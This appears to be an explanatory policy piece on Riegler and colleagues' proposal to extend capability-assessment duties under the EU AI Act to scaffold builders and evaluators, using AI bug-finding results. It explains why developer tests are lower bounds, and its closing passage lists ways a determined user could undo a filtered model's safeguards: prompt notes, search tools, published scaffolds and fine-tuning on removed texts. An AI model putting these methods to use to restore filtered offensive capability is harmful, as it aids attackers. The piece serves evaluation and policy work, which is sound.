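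Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the responsibilities of its provider. But the law doesn't clearly cover people who build scaffolds. The European Commission's guidance treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the compute used to train the original, and a scaffold takes no training compute. Many scaffolds also stay inside the organisation that built them, so rules about placing products on the market may never apply.

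The proposed duty would apply to evaluators, companies that build models into products, and others who publish or rely on capability figures. It is meant to make those figures trustworthy and wouldn't directly stop anyone from attacking.

### Why a developer's own test gives a lower bound

A developer tests its model with the scaffolds, prompts and budget it has, and someone else may later find a better combination. The developer's best score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability with the best possible scaffold, which could be much higher. A developer that had tested GLM-5.1 only with Galea Curmi and Wilde's short prompt would have missed more than half of what the model found with the long one.

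The result holds only for the bugs in the test. If the scaffold was tuned on those bugs, or the model's training data included information about them, the score may overstate how well the system finds other bugs.

The choice of scaffold also affects measurements of a filter's effect. Suppose a developer's test shows an unfiltered model finding 12 more bugs than a filtered one. Each model's score is a lower bound on how many bugs it can find, but 12 is not a lower bound on the difference. A better scaffold might narrow the gap by helping the filtered model more, or widen it by helping the unfiltered model more.

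### Objections to the proposal

Riegler and colleagues accept that restricting access delays attackers, but they think the delay is shorter than policymakers assume. About three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute tested another developer's model, which scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. This shows that a second company had caught up, but not that attackers could freely use either model, so the restrictions may have delayed attackers for longer than the comparison suggests.

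Another objection is that scaffolds need expertise, so restricting the best models still stops the typical attacker. Riegler and colleagues' better answer is that scaffolds become widely available once someone publishes them, as OSS-CRS illustrates. They also answer that policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who already have the expertise, but this doesn't fit the developers' own policies. The Frontier Model Forum finds that almost all of the developers' thresholds concern help for people with limited skills, and that they generally don't discuss highly skilled groups.

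They concede that nine planted bugs in one program don't support a general claim, and they rely on AgentFlow's results and the Fable 5 episode too. They also concede that attackers will ignore any duty to assess their scaffolds. They say restrictions on models remain necessary against attackers, so they want system-level assessment as well as these restrictions.

Developers would keep some duties too. Riegler and colleagues want them to publish their models' scores as lower bounds, say how they obtained them, and test most thoroughly before releasing open weights, since they lose control afterwards. A thorough test of a filtered model would have to include what a determined user would try, such as adding notes on common weaknesses to the prompt, giving the model a search tool, using a published scaffold, and fine-tuning on the texts that were filtered out.
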